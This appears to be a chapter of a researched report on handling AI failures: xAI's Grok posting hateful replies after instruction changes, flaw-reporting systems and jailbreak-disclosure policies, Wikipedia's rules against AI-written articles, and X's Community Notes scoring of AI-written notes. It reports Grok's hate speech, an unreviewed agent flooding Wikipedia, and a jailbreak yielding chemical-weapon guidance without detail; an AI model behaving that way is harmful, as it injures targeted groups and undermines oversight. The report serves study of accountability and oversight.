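The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. That evening the company said it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). X deleted some of the posts within hours, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reported, but screenshots survived. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

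The fault was easier to notice because Grok's replies were public, but xAI had to delete posts as well as fix the instructions. Grok matched the tone of the thread, so a hateful reply left in place might have influenced the next one.

xAI had promised tighter control over Grok's instructions only two months earlier. In May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized modification", Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about subjects such as baseball. The company said that employees would no longer be able to change the system prompt without review. In July, however, the instructions returned through a change to other code, which a review limited to edits of the prompt could easily miss.

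### Incident databases and standard flaw reports

In all these cases the company investigated its own product and decided what to publish. Public incident databases keep a record that the company does not control. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, for example, which groups them under a numbered entry for each event. Its entry on OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account includes TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026).

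Researchers can search such a database for similar failures at different companies, but they can't use it to estimate how common those failures are, because a shooting attracts far more reports than bad advice in a private chat. An entry also doesn't oblige a provider to fix anything.

A flaw report is meant to reach someone who can fix the problem, ideally before it does harm. Participants at a 2024 workshop called for standardised reports and disclosure programmes, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and co-authors developed the idea of a standard report into a proposal for flaw reporting by outsiders. The proposal defined flaws broadly, covering behaviour that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, GPT-4o's sycophancy was a flaw even before anybody acted on the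 model's advice.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model's version, the app and the user's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left such details to a free-text box. Better forms might have helped Anthropic separate its overlapping bugs sooner.

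Companies also tended not to share the reports they received, even though the same jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models. A researcher who wants to warn every affected company has to find and complete a separate form for each.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, to replace those forms with one. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it produces a report that software can process and suggests who should receive it.

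The flaw-reporting tool was released publicly as a demonstration in July 2026, when only a few organisations were receiving reports through it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers had tried early versions and helped improve the form. It is still unknown whether the tool leads to more reports or faster corrections.

### What providers accept from outside researchers

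Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 findings between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Programmes for unsafe model behaviour are newer and narrower. The table shows the main channels that four companies offered in 2026.

| Company | Channel | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
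| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Excludes general jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty Program | Selected researchers | Covers only biological risks |
| Anthropic | Model safety bounty | Selected researchers | Requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak form | Anyone | Covers only biological threats |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Covers only Claude Fable 5 and pays nothing |
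| Google | Ratings and legal complaints in its products | Users | Does not guarantee action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Safety email address | Anyone | Its bounty excludes model faults |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers agents that attackers can hijack, but only if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading an account ban, the weakness that the Tumbler Ridge case exposed. OpenAI (2026) may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Under these terms, a gradual change in a model's personality would be harder to submit than a fault that a researcher can demonstrate on demand.

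OpenAI runs a private programme for biological risks that focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. It doubled the top reward to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Both authors work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before a company has fixed it could help an attacker. They object to secrecy without an end date, which can also leave researchers unsure whether they may warn other affected companies. They prefer the older practice in computer security, where researchers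 gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it.

A fixed deadline for disclosing jailbreaks works only if companies can fix them within a few months. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason not to have a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If Google is right about the hardest cases, those would need a longer deadline, because the standard one could expose a flaw that still works.

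Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks involving biological weapons. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose help site has a public form for universal jailbreaks of this kind. Their complaint is stronger for xAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. As with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of OpenAI, this doesn't show whether anyone acted on the report.

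Legal scholars have warned that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this legal risk discourages companies from acknowledging reports, though they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. A law could reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring companies to acknowledge serious reports, or by limiting how plaintiffs can use a report that the company investigated promptly. The second option would also make it harder to hold a company responsible for harm it had known about.

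## Community rules on AI-written text

Volunteers who run a website can decide what stays on its pages, but they can't retrain the model behind a bad article or close its author's chatbot account. A community rule on AI-written text must specify what people may not post, which signs count as evidence, who may remove text and how sure they must be. It must also specify what happens to the person who posted the text and how that person can object.

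English Wikipedia, the encyclopedia's largest edition, has written rules on all of these questions. Its volunteer editors developed them in stages, usually after finding a gap in the previous rule.

### Wikipedia's rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 a group of editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair or remove AI-written passages. By early 2026 it had more than 200 registered volunteers, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes one of the project's examples, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage cited real German and French sources, so a reader who didn't open them would have had no reason to doubt it. Both sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

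At first the volunteers had no quick way to delete a whole article of this kind. Deletion normally requires agreement in a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025 editors added a new reason, called G15, for "speedy deletion", which skips this discussion. Anyone can request a speedy deletion, but only administrators, who are editors with extra powers, can carry it out.

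Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule G15 covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that nobody seems to have reviewed, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. The evidence can be a leftover chatbot message (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"), unusual technical markup, or citations that don't exist or make no sense. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article. Administrators have to rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link. One bad citation isn't enough for deletion, and neither is a high score from an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text.

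These conditions protect innocent writers, but they also mean that G15 works best against people who didn't read what they posted. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, examined articles that a detector had flagged. According to its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, about 7% of them cited sources that didn't exist, and more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited source didn't support. An administrator who looks only for invented sources would miss most of the articles with unsupported claims.

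Wikipedia's next rule, a guideline of 24 November 2025, told editors not to use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not prohibit adding AI-written paragraphs to existing articles. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, administrators received more and more reports about AI over the following months, and editors felt overwhelmed.

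On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors voted about 44 to 2 to replace the guideline with one that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that some editors praised the new guideline's simplicity, while the veteran editor David Lovett thought it still wasn't strict enough.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions if they follow separate guidance. The editing exception originally allowed "refinements", but a week later Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allowed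 only "basic copyedits".

The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style and wording alone don't justify a penalty. Editors should also consider whether the text meets the site's content policies and what else the person has recently written.

### From a suspicious phrase to a deletion

A volunteer usually starts with a search. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* suggests searching for several phrases typical of AI-written text at once, such as "stands as a testament" together with "pivotal". Some phrases can also help date the text. Text that overuses "delve", for example, was probably written in 2023 or early 2024.

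The volunteer then finds the edit that added the passage. If it was made before 2023, a language model almost certainly didn't write the passage. The guide warns that suspected passages turn out to be this old "startlingly often". Language models learned to write from human prose, including Wikipedia's, so some human writing resembles theirs.

If the date fits, the volunteer compares the passage with its sources and looks at the same person's other edits. The volunteer must remove any invented citation, along with the claim it supports. Under Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, volunteers should not stop at cosmetic repairs. Removing the odd bold type but leaving a false claim makes the article worse in one respect, because the next volunteer will have less reason to suspect the claim.

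林 reports that the project advises volunteers to talk to a suspected AI user first, and to ask when they are unsure. Volunteers can also issue increasingly serious warnings or take the case to a public noticeboard, where other editors examine it.

| Action | Who can take it | What it requires | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or remove a passage | Any editor | A fault, such as an unsupported claim | Discuss it, or restore the text with better sources |
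| Delete a page under G15 | An administrator | Clear signs that nobody reviewed AI-written text | Object on the page's discussion page, or ask for a review after deletion |
| Undo a known AI user's edits in bulk | Any editor | A history of AI use and several further conditions | Check the text and its sources, then restore it |
| Delete that user's articles | An administrator, after five days' notice | The same conditions, and no other significant contributor | Remove the notice after the same check, or ask for the article back |
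| Block an editor | An administrator | More evidence than style | Appeal against the block |

A separate rule for discussion pages lets editors strike out or collapse a comment that a model obviously wrote. The guide advises asking the person who posted it to make the argument in their own words. Even a comment with no factual errors is a problem, because other volunteers have to spend time answering an argument that nobody made the effort to write.

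### Seconds to write, hours to check

A model can write an encyclopedia article in seconds, but a volunteer checking it has to open each source and find the passage that is supposed to support each claim. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract, under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Editors used to be able to judge that effort from the writing. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, says in the organization's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that plausible AI text has made the writing an unreliable sign of effort. For example, someone promoting a company no longer has to learn Wikipedia's neutral tone.

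AI agents make the imbalance worse. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages. Lebleu, who co-founded the cleanup project and proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and do far more damage than a person using a chatbot.

If an agent posts an article every ten minutes and a volunteer needs half an hour to check each one, a day's 144 articles take 72 hours to check, or a full working day for nine people. If 30 of them contain leftover chatbot messages, an administrator might delete those in two minutes each under the speedy deletion rule G15. The other 114 would still take 57 hours. Speedy deletion would therefore save less than a fifth of the work, because it deals with the articles that are easiest to judge.

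Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if the person who made them has a history of AI use. That person must also be blocked for using AI, be inactive or have agreed to the cleanup, unless editors at a noticeboard approve the removal. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that a model very likely wrote. Anyone may restore the text after reviewing all of it and its sources. In the example, a single investigation of the agent's account could replace most of the 72 hours.

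Presumptive removal leaves the checking to whoever wants to keep the text, which seems fair when the author didn't check it. It will also remove some accurate edits that nobody has time to check. The rule is hardest on editors who are only away for a while. An editor who makes five or fewer edits to articles in 30 days counts as inactive, so someone could return from a long holiday to find a year of contributions removed. A noticeboard decision can also go wrong if one person joins the discussion under several names.

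Wikipedia also tries to intervene before publication. Since 24 September 2026, its visual editor has warned people who paste a long enough passage that carries hidden information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can remove the passage or keep it and give a reason. The warning takes volunteers almost no work and may help people who don't know the rule. But the software can't check whether the passage is true, and it detects only the hidden information, which a person could probably remove by pasting the text into a plain-text program first.

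Software projects have the same problem with bug reports. Until the end of January 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a bug bounty that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments after it received a large number of worthless reports, many of them AI-written. The share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

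Ending the payments reduced the incentive to send careless reports, and nobody had to work out which ones a model had written. But it also took a reward away from careful researchers. A ban on AI would instead have excluded useful reports, since curl's developers had recently fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher found with AI tools.

### A ban in German, a tool in Korean

German Wikipedia adopted its ban a month before the English edition's March guideline. The vote ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 in favour (65.8%) and 108 against. Some opponents argued that such a sweeping decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the ban missed by three votes.

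The German policy prohibits text that a language model created or edited, in both articles and discussions. Editors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, look for material that they then evaluate themselves, and translate from other editions if they fully check the translation. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but only when the evidence is very clear, and there should be no block at all in cases of doubt.

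Critics of the ban objected that the community could not reliably prove that a model wrote something, and predicted endless arguments over suspected violations. This is a serious weakness if the ban is meant to catch people. But a rule can also work by telling honest contributors what the community expects, and many of them will comply without enforcement. Because the standard of proof is high, the policy will probably depend more on voluntary compliance than on blocks.

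Korean editors took a different approach and built their own AI tool, WikiVault, which one editor developed with support from Wikimedia Korea. It mainly translates articles from English Wikipedia, including their links, citations and templates, and the user corrects the result before publishing it. It can also draft a short article from sources it finds through Google. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, analysed Korean Wikipedia's editing records and interviewed ten of the tool's users.

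Only 55 people, most of them experienced editors, used WikiVault in its first ten months, but their work with it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content. These articles were longer than others and attracted more readers. Every edit made with the tool carries a visible tag, so anyone can see that a model was involved.

Even under these favourable conditions, reviewers couldn't keep up. Korean editors had to organise new reviewing efforts and eventually limited how much people could use the tool. The imbalance between writing and checking can therefore arise without dishonesty or carelessness. Translation also carried over English Wikipedia's judgments about what deserves coverage and how to present it, which checking the citations wouldn't reveal.

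The English and German bans both allow AI-assisted translation, so the Korean experience conflicts with them less than it first appears to. It also doesn't show that beginners could use such a tool safely. For *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), Zhou, Cho and Terveen interviewed 16 editors who had used language models. Experienced editors knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's norms, and others received their edits well. Newcomers relied on the model for knowledge they lacked, couldn't judge what it gave them, and had more of their edits rejected. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest why the same tool can help experienced editors and cause problems for newcomers.

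### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Large commercial platforms have mostly avoided bans. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules or statements about AI-generated content. Most of these applied existing content rules to AI material or dealt with labelling it. Only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had a site-wide ban. The study collected the policies between April and June 2025, so some may have changed since.

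Stack Overflow banned AI-written text in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, because people were posting large numbers of answers that looked good but were often wrong. In 2023 the company that owns the site restricted volunteer moderators from suspending people for suspected AI use, saying that their methods caught too many innocent users. Many moderators went on strike for about two months, until the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use.

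Reddit leaves most decisions about AI-written text to its communities, called subreddits. For the 2025 study *AI Rules?*, Travis Lloyd and co-authors collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits. Few had a rule on AI, but the number that did more than doubled in about a year. These rules were more common in large communities and those about art or celebrities, and less common in those for social support. Many of the rules concerned images.

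In a separate study, Lloyd and two colleagues interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI-generated content. The moderators had no dependable detector and relied on signs that were slow to check and often misleading. They still limited the disruption somewhat, partly by explaining to members what the community wanted. This fits the argument that a rule can be useful even when moderators can prove few violations.

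### When the text follows the rules

In a support forum, an answer can be polite, accurate and on topic but still wrong for the person who asked. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied this in five subreddits where people discuss recovery from opioid use. They compiled the communities' norms from the written rules, comments that members had voted up or down, and 61 earlier research articles. They then had GPT-4 write replies to requests for support and Llama 3 judge whether the replies followed each norm. People checked some of these judgments.

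| Norm | Result for GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| Avoid overwhelming the person with information | 85% followed it |
| Offer reassurance | 60% followed it |
| Avoid telling the person what to do | 35% broke it |
| Match the support to what the person needs | 40% broke it |

More importantly, three of the researchers, with expertise in such forums and in clinical matters, read the replies and found that they could satisfy a norm without helping. Some offered too much validation to a person in distress, and others too little. They warned that such replies could leave people unable to decide what to do, or less inclined to take part in the community.

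Members value replies that draw on lived experience. A model can write "when I went through withdrawal", in the form the community expects, but the claim would be false. If the model leaves such claims out, its reply lacks the personal experience that members came for.

The percentages are weak evidence of what appears on these forums today, because the version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023 and members who post AI-written replies would choose which ones to share and might edit them. The problem with lived experience, however, doesn't depend on how capable the model is. At least one of the five communities has a rule encouraging members to disclose AI use. That seems more useful here than an accuracy test, because it lets the person asking decide how much the reply is worth.

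### Judging the author or the text

The main objection to rules against AI-written text is that people and software misjudge which text is AI-written. The AI Cleanup guide cites research in which frequent users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time, while infrequent users did only slightly better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-written has "probably falsely accused one editor".

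That conclusion comes from confusing accuracy with precision. It would be correct if half of the pages the expert examined were AI-written, but the table is based on an assumed 5%, or 500 AI-written articles among 10,000 new ones.

| Judge | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on both kinds of article | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 475 | 475 | 50% |
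| Recall of 90%, false positive rate of 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |

In practice, volunteers start with suspicious phrases instead of examining articles at random, so a larger share of what they read is AI-written and their precision is higher. Asking several people also helps. In the research that the guide cites, a majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only one article in 300. This is a good reason to take doubtful cases to a noticeboard instead of leaving them to one confident volunteer.

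Detectors have improved too. The guide puts the accuracy of the best ones, which usually cost money, above 95%. Before Wiki Education adopted a detector from the company Pangram Labs, it ran years of past student work through the software, which flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of those older texts were tested. No hits among 1,000 texts, for example, would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. Old texts are also an easy test, because their writers had not yet picked up phrases common in chatbot output or used a chatbot to correct their grammar.

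In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set two detectors so that they wrongly flagged 1% of older articles. The detectors then flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024. If the error rate was the same for the new articles, roughly one flag in five was false. That share of false flags is acceptable for estimating a trend, which was the researchers' purpose, but not for punishing individuals.

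A false accusation can also be hard to overturn. Wikipedia's advice on appeals warns that administrators are likely to reject an unblock request that appears AI-written. Someone blocked because of their natural writing style may therefore lose the appeal for the same reason. One easy improvement would be for administrators to ask about the disputed edits before rejecting such a request.

One reply to the objection is that communities should judge the quality and sourcing of a text, regardless of who or what wrote it. The forum discussion *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?* includes a similar rule drafted by members of OpenWrt, which makes free software for internet routers. The rule would prohibit AI-generated content without human oversight and make contributors responsible for the content's neutrality, verifiability and sourcing. People who cite sources correctly would not break such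 a rule just because they write like a machine.

There is some evidence that checking sources would catch much of the harmful material. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told Wiki Education's panel that whenever the detector flagged a student's text, he could find some way it failed Wikipedia's verifiability standard. This would be stronger evidence if he had searched as hard for faults in work the detector hadn't flagged.

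A source check can also make a detector's mistakes less harmful. In the last row of the table, the detector flags 545 articles. If two-thirds of the AI-written ones and a tenth of the human-written ones failed a source check, that would leave about 300 AI-written articles and 10 human-written ones, a precision of 97%. The 10 human authors would still have to correct their articles, but for a fault that anyone can verify. About 150 flagged AI-written articles would pass the source check, which is a failure if the aim is to keep AI out, but much less of one if the aim is to prevent errors.

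Judging only quality requires slow work that volunteers can't keep up with. A ban on AI-written text lets them refuse an article before they have checked all of it, and makes clear to contributors that they shouldn't submit such text. English Wikipedia's mixture of rules is a reasonable compromise. Volunteers can use suspicion about the author to decide what to check, but they need better evidence to delete a page or block a person. In a recovery forum, quality alone is a poor test because members want to know that a person is answering them.

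Communities also need to judge a text separately from the person who submitted it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the panel that some of the flags on her students' work came from AI-written text already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. The detector had flagged those passages correctly, but an instructor who treated the flags as proof that a student had used AI would have accused the wrong person.

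## How readers' ratings decide which AI-written notes are shown

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections and context to posts, allows software to write notes and labels those notes for raters. Volunteers rate all notes in the same way, and X shows the ones that people with different views find helpful. Raters therefore don't have to work out whether a model wrote a note, as Wikipedia's volunteers often must before they can apply a rule to a text.

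X lets these volunteers, called contributors, leave notes on any post, including those by a chatbot, so they can correct a false claim in one of Grok's public replies. A note would not change the model, however, and could not have removed the instructions behind Grok's hateful posts of July 2025. Nobody can add a note to an answer in a private chat.

In July 2025 X invited developers to build AI note writers. Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) reported that each would have to write practice notes first, and that people would still decide which notes appeared. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues on X's Community Notes team, describes the entry test. A new writer submits 50 notes, of which at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an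 automated check for abuse. A classifier also predicts whether raters will find the notes helpful.

An AI writer that passes gets a daily quota, which depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all its recent notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. By the end of June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

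### The scoring formula

Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then tries to explain every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | A starting level that is the same for all ratings |
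| Rater's leniency | How generous this person is compared with other raters, whatever the note |
| Note's helpfulness | How well the note does beyond what the other terms explain |
| Rater's viewpoint | The person's position on a scale that the software infers from past ratings |
| Note's viewpoint | The position on that scale of the people who tend to like the note |

The software places raters who like the same notes close together on a scale, without being given their politics. This scale closely matches the political one, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. The predicted rating includes the product of the rater's and the note's positions on the scale, so it rises when both are on the same side of zero and falls when they are on opposite sides.

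Every hour, the software searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty on values far from zero. The penalty's weight is 0.15 for the mean, leniency and helpfulness, but only 0.03 for the viewpoints. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X currently shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks, such as whether helpful ratings outnumber unhelpful ones by a large enough margin. X labels a note "not helpful" if its helpfulness is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Other notes keep the status "needs more ratings". X locks a note's status after two weeks.

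Since late 2025, a second scoring model has also been able to publish some notes with fewer ratings than the formula requires.

### Two notes with the same average rating

Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty are in camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and ten are in camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.2 and everyone's leniency is zero. Everyone in camp A rates the first note helpful, and everyone in camp B rates it unhelpful. Half of each camp rates the second note "helpful" and the other half rates it "somewhat helpful".

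Without penalties, two equations per note give the answer. With h for a note's helpfulness and v for its viewpoint, the first note has to satisfy

camp A: 0.2 + h + v = 1
camp B: 0.2 + h − v = 0

so h is 0.3 and v is 0.5. For the second note both right-hand sides are 0.75, which makes h 0.55 and v zero.

The penalties lower the scores. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling a note's helpfulness towards zero. The penalty on the note's viewpoint is a fifth as strong.

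| | Liked by one camp | Liked moderately by both |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of raters who chose "helpful" | 75% | 50% |
| Helpfulness without penalties | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness with penalties | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Viewpoint with penalties | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The first note would do better under a majority vote. Here it fails both conditions, and more support from camp A would hardly help. If 300 people from camp A rated it helpful instead of 30, 97% of all raters would be in favour, but its helpfulness would rise only from 0.24 to 0.26. The software attributes most of their support to their viewpoint, because doing so incurs a smaller penalty than raising the note's helpfulness. It can't account for support from both camps in this way, so it raises the note's helpfulness instead.

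In a passage quoted in *Community Notes by X*, the designers said they valued precision over recall because showing poor notes would endanger the community and the company's reputation.

The number of ratings matters too. If k people rate a note, then

helpfulness = average unexplained part of the ratings × k ÷ (k + 9)

where the unexplained part is what remains after subtracting the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint terms. With the same overall mean of 0.2 and two camps of equal size that agree, a note needs these average ratings:

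| Number of ratings | Average rating needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.64 |

Eight ratings would not be enough for a note to appear, even if all of them were favorable. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that a note on X effectively needs about ten ratings.

A side effect of the formula, which Laprevotte also points out, is that a mildly favourable rating can keep a note from appearing. In the example, a "somewhat helpful" rating is 0.3 above the overall mean, but this is less than the threshold of 0.40, so the rating pulls down a note that is close to the threshold.

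X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the code, and 99.7% of its results matched the status that X had given the note.

### What a note achieves, and when

Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Stefan Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned people in a survey experiment to see notes on posts. Notes chosen by the formula did better on the main measures than the average note. On Twitter itself, people who saw the chosen notes were less likely to reshare the posts. The company was testing its own product, but later research also found that notes reduced sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which the spread of misleading posts fell by an average of 62%.

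Most of a post's audience has usually seen it by the time a note appears. Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its note at 26 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, reported a median of more than 15 hours in comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Both figures can be right, because a few very late notes raise an average more than a median.

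Laprevotte also cites research in which notes appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the post's total engagement.

AI writers can shorten only part of this delay. They choose from lists of posts that users have asked X to check or otherwise questioned. In June 2026 the typical post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list and ten hours old when it reached the smallest, the only one open to new AI writers. Once a note is written, people still have to rate it. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

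### Notes that never get enough ratings

By Laprevotte's count, about 9% of notes are eventually shown. In *Briefing*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta (2026) reports that 88% still have the status "needs more ratings" and that this share has been fairly stable for three years. Meta, which uses a similar system, told its Oversight Board that it published only 6% of proposed notes, and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate for it to expand its pilot to more countries.

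A good note can stay undecided because too few people rate it. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which gave them practically no chance of being shown. Laprevotte reran the formula and examined about 530,000 undecided notes that had met every condition except the helpfulness threshold. A third would have reached that threshold with enough further ratings like those they already had. But 69% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after their third day.

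Laprevotte proposes a rule that depends less on volume. X would publish a note if the evidence for it was at least as strong as the evidence for several notes already published, meaning at least as much support and as many raters from each camp, and no more opposition. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X had not. A representative sample of people rated these about as highly as the notes that X had published but the rule would not have.

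However, the median gain was only 0.9 hours for notes that both methods published. The new rule also missed about a quarter of the notes that X had shown, so it looks more useful as an addition to the formula than as a replacement.

### AI-written notes against human ones

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI-written notes do better than human-written ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

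| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on X (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, counting only people who rated every note (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The R Street Institute's comparison favours AI writers because they write about posts that users have already questioned. Human writers can pick any post, including ones that few raters will see.

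The second comparison has the opposite bias. On posts with both kinds of note, the human one came first two-thirds of the time, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings against 22 for AI notes. Under the scoring formula, the number of ratings can decide whether a note appears. If the unexplained part of the ratings averages 0.5, a note with 51 ratings has a helpfulness of 0.43 and appears, while an equally good note with 22 ratings has 0.35 and doesn't.

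In the third comparison, which is the fairest, AI notes scored 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes scored 0.18, a small but statistically significant lead for the AI notes. Very few notes reached the threshold because each had so few ratings, and the difference in the share shown could be due to chance.

The lead also depended on raters' political leaning. When Li and Bakker analysed all the ratings, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Raters could see the AI label, so their opinion of the text can't be separated from their opinion of AI. Li and Bakker also studied only their own AI writer.

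Raters catch some of the mistakes in AI-written notes. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, found numerous AI notes that were wrong or lacked important context. One said that an incident in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, apparently failing to account for his second term. Raters kept that note from appearing, but they have less control over drafts that leave the system. Another mistaken AI note, about a clip from the news channel MSNBC, spread as a screenshot although raters never approved it.

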